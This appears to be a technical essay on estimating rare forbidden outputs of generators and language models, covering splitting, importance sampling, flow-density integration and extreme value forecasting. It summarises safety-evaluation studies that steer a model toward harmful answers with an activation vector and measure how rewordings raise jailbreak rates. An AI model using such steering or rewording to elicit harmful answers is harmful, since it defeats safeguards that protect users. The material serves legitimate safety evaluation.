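Suppose a robot controller produces a path that hits a post once in a billion draws. One path in ten may come within 50 centimeters of the post, one in ten of those within 35 centimeters, and so on through nine stages. Each stage is common enough to measure, and the product of the nine shares is the leakage. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe an adaptive version, which works like this for a generator:

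1. Draw 10,000 latents and measure how close each output comes to the forbidden region.
2. Set a threshold that only the closest tenth meet, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again.
4. Change each copy by small random steps that preserve the latent distribution, rejecting any step that takes its output outside the threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold is the forbidden region itself.

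If the copies spread out well in step 4, the standard error after nine stages is about 9 percent. The method uses 90,000 latents, and the random steps may add a few million runs of the generator. Direct sampling needs 100 billion runs.

The copies don't always spread out. If the closest paths in the first round all pass to the left of the post, but most collisions come from a separate group of latents, the method may never find that group. The method also needs a measure of closeness, because a detector that outputs only yes or no provides no intermediate stages.

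### Integrating a flow's density

A normalizing flow gives the exact density of every output, so its leakage is the integral of that density over the forbidden region. To estimate the integral, a program can draw points uniformly from the region, average their densities and multiply by the region's volume. The accuracy depends on how much the density varies inside the region, not on how improbable the region is. For the generator g(z) = 10z, outputs between 100 and 101 have probability 4.9 × 10⁻²⁴. The density varies less than threefold across that interval, so a hundred points give a standard error of 3 percent.

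*Efficient CDF Approximations for Normalizing Flows* (Sastry, Lehrmann and colleagues, 2022) estimates leakage using only the forbidden region's boundary. The method first rewrites the flow so that its latents are uniform on a cube, where probability equals volume. The leakage is then the volume of the set of latents that the flow sends into the forbidden region. The divergence theorem gives this volume from the set's surface, much as a surveyor calculates a field's area from its corners. The program divides the boundary into small flat pieces and keeps splitting those that seem least accurate.

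They compared it with direct sampling and with uniform sampling inside the region, using 4,000 points for each method. The table shows the average error relative to a reference estimate from two million points.

| Dimensions | Direct sampling | Uniform points in the region | Boundary method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.15% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 6.6% | 4.5% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% |

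The boundary method loses its advantage by five dimensions, and a common robot arm has seven joints. Sastry and colleagues also excluded regions with a probability below 1 percent, because the relative errors of the sampling methods made the comparison unstable. The experiment therefore doesn't show how any of the three methods performs on very small leakage. Uniform sampling should still work for a small region in a few dimensions if the flow computes its densities accurately there.

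### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several estimators of how often a model outputs a particular target token when given random prompts, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Python tokens. The models were Transformers with one, two and four layers, and they always chose their most likely next token. Wu and Hilton ran 4.3 billion random prompts through each model to find the true frequencies and selected targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimator could use only about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for direct sampling to find most targets even once.

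Two of the estimators use importance sampling. One samples prompts with more of the tokens that tend to raise the target's logit, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that raise the logit only in combination.

Two other estimators work without searching for a prompt that produces the target. The better one records the model's last hidden vector for many random prompts and splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,000 vectors into about four billion artificial ones, and the estimator counts how many of these would produce the target. The estimate is only correct if the two parts are independent, which being uncorrelated does not guarantee.

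Importance sampling gave the best results, followed by the pairing method. The simplest estimator, which fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, was barely better than always guessing the same number. However, many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer who needs an estimate doesn't have.

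They still think it is worth developing methods that don't search for violations. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate its probability as zero, but treating the hash as random immediately gives a good estimate.

Parulekar and Liu used the same models and targets without the fitted adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and the pairing method tended to overestimate their probabilities. Their own method applies splitting to the last hidden vector and measures closeness as the target's logit minus the highest other logit. Its estimates were less biased than the pairing method's but more scattered from token to token. It samples hidden vectors from a fitted distribution rather than the model's real one, and they traced some severe underestimates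 to a poor fit in the tails.

Which method does better depends on how heavily the loss penalizes each kind of error. Wu and Hilton's loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The pairing method does better than splitting under this loss because it tends to overestimate. When the two penalties are about equal, splitting does better on two of the three models and ties on the third.

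For a deployed model, the prompt is often known and the answer is random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed request. The method samples answers from an unsafe version of the model, made by adding a vector to its internal activations, and weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. To keep the weights stable, the method can blend the two models' token probabilities or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens.

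On 313 harmful requests, the method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct estimates from 10,000 answers per request, and its results mostly agreed with them. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully under greedy decoding, but it answered 74 percent harmfully at least once in 10,000 random answers. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, a harmless-looking rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015.

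Nobody has checked the first of those two figures by direct sampling. Ten thousand clean answers only bound the leakage at 3 in 10,000, and Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no harmful answers from their comparison. They also use a language model as the judge and acknowledge that it makes mistakes. Importance sampling doesn't correct those mistakes, because with more samples the estimate approaches the probability that the judge flags an answer, rightly or wrongly.

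*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read, without building an unsafe model. The program cuts a story at a random point, lets the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version so that difficult texts become more common. It repeats this with stronger and weaker preferences for difficult text, then combines the results into an estimate for the original model. With about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million direct samples, it measured probability densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling did. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of the rarest estimates by nearly their full value, so those are reliable only to about an order of magnitude.

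### Forecasting from a small set of prompts

A developer may want to know the worst leakage among 100,000 future prompts after testing only 1,000. Jones and colleagues estimate the leakage p of each tested prompt and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory predicts that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly with that score. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the highest score among the 100,000 prompts.

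For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a leakage of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The value of −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the method assumes that it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. It therefore forecasts a leakage of 0.2 percent for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7 percent for the worst of 100,000, even though no tested prompt leaked more than about once in 10,000 answers.

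Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts that ask Claude models how to make dangerous substances. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method.

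Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model but ignores all other wordings of the same instructions. A smaller test with sampled answers also produced accurate forecasts. Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates and used 30 percent of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases in the other 70 percent. The predictions were good, but the second group was just over twice as large as the first, so the experiment hardly tests extrapolation.

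The forecasts by Jones and colleagues cover at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test. They also assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, which fails when attackers adapt to the model.

The size of the reference sample limits how rare an event each study could check:

| Study | What is random | Rare event | Reference sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu | Prompt | A given token ranks first | 4.3 billion prompts |
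| Angell and colleagues | Answer | A judge rates the answer harmful | 10,000 answers per request |
| Dorman and colleagues | Answer | A story is very hard to read | 4.2 million stories |
| Jones and colleagues | Prompt | A prompt has unusually high leakage | Up to 90,000 prompts for the worst case |

Even the largest reference is imprecise for the lowest probabilities it covers. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so the measured frequency treated as its true probability has a relative standard error of about 50 percent.

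### What no sample can show

One confirmed forbidden output proves that a program's leakage is positive, but leakage could still be positive after any number of clean outputs. An estimate of zero from importance sampling or splitting is even weaker evidence of zero leakage, since the search may have missed forbidden outputs.

A prior doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a tester thinks a model's leakage is equally likely to be exactly zero or one in a billion. A million clean outputs raise the probability of zero leakage from 50 to 50.025 percent. If the tester instead spreads the other 50 percent evenly over all leakages between 0 and 1, the same test raises the probability of zero leakage to 99.9999 percent. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the assumption that a leaky model would leak a lot.

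A claim of exact exclusion must therefore be proved from a feature of the architecture, such as a token mask or an output layer that can only produce allowed outputs. Certified upper bounds also require a proof. Testing these systems is still worthwhile, because a single violation reveals a bug or a false assumption.

### Checks that combine theory and measurement

If a continuous generator produces outputs from two allowed sets equally often, its leakage is at least 2Φ(W/L) − 1, where 2W is the width of the gap between the sets and L is the generator's Lipschitz constant. A developer can train models on data with several gap widths and compare each model's measured leakage with this minimum, much as Soh and Lim did with parallel strips. L has to be estimated separately for each width, because networks often become steeper when the gap widens.

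If the measured leakage is far above the minimum, better training could reduce it without making the network steeper. If it is below the minimum, one of the inputs is wrong. Most likely the estimate of L is too low, but the detector may be missing violations, or the model may use one side much more than the other. The formula also gives the minimum L for a measured leakage. With W = 1 and a leakage of 0.5 percent, L must be at least 160, so a measured steepness of 20 must be too low.

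A developer can also search for a forbidden output without random sampling. The developer starts with two latents whose outputs lie on opposite sides of the gap and tests the latent halfway between them. If its output is allowed, the developer keeps the half of the line whose ends still give outputs on opposite sides, and repeats the test. If the starting latents are 5 units apart, the gap is 2 units wide and L is 1,000, this finds a forbidden output within 12 steps, however small the leakage. If the search reaches adjacent floating-point numbers without finding one, the generator either jumps across the gap or is too steep for the computer to distinguish from one that does.

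Estimators for rare events also need testing. In the example of the robot and the post, a developer could temporarily forbid every path within 30 centimeters of the post, so that violations are common enough to count directly. If splitting or importance sampling gives a different result from the direct count, its estimate for actual collisions should not be trusted. A language model that samples from its full softmax allows an even simpler check, because an estimate of exactly zero for any string within the length limit must be wrong.
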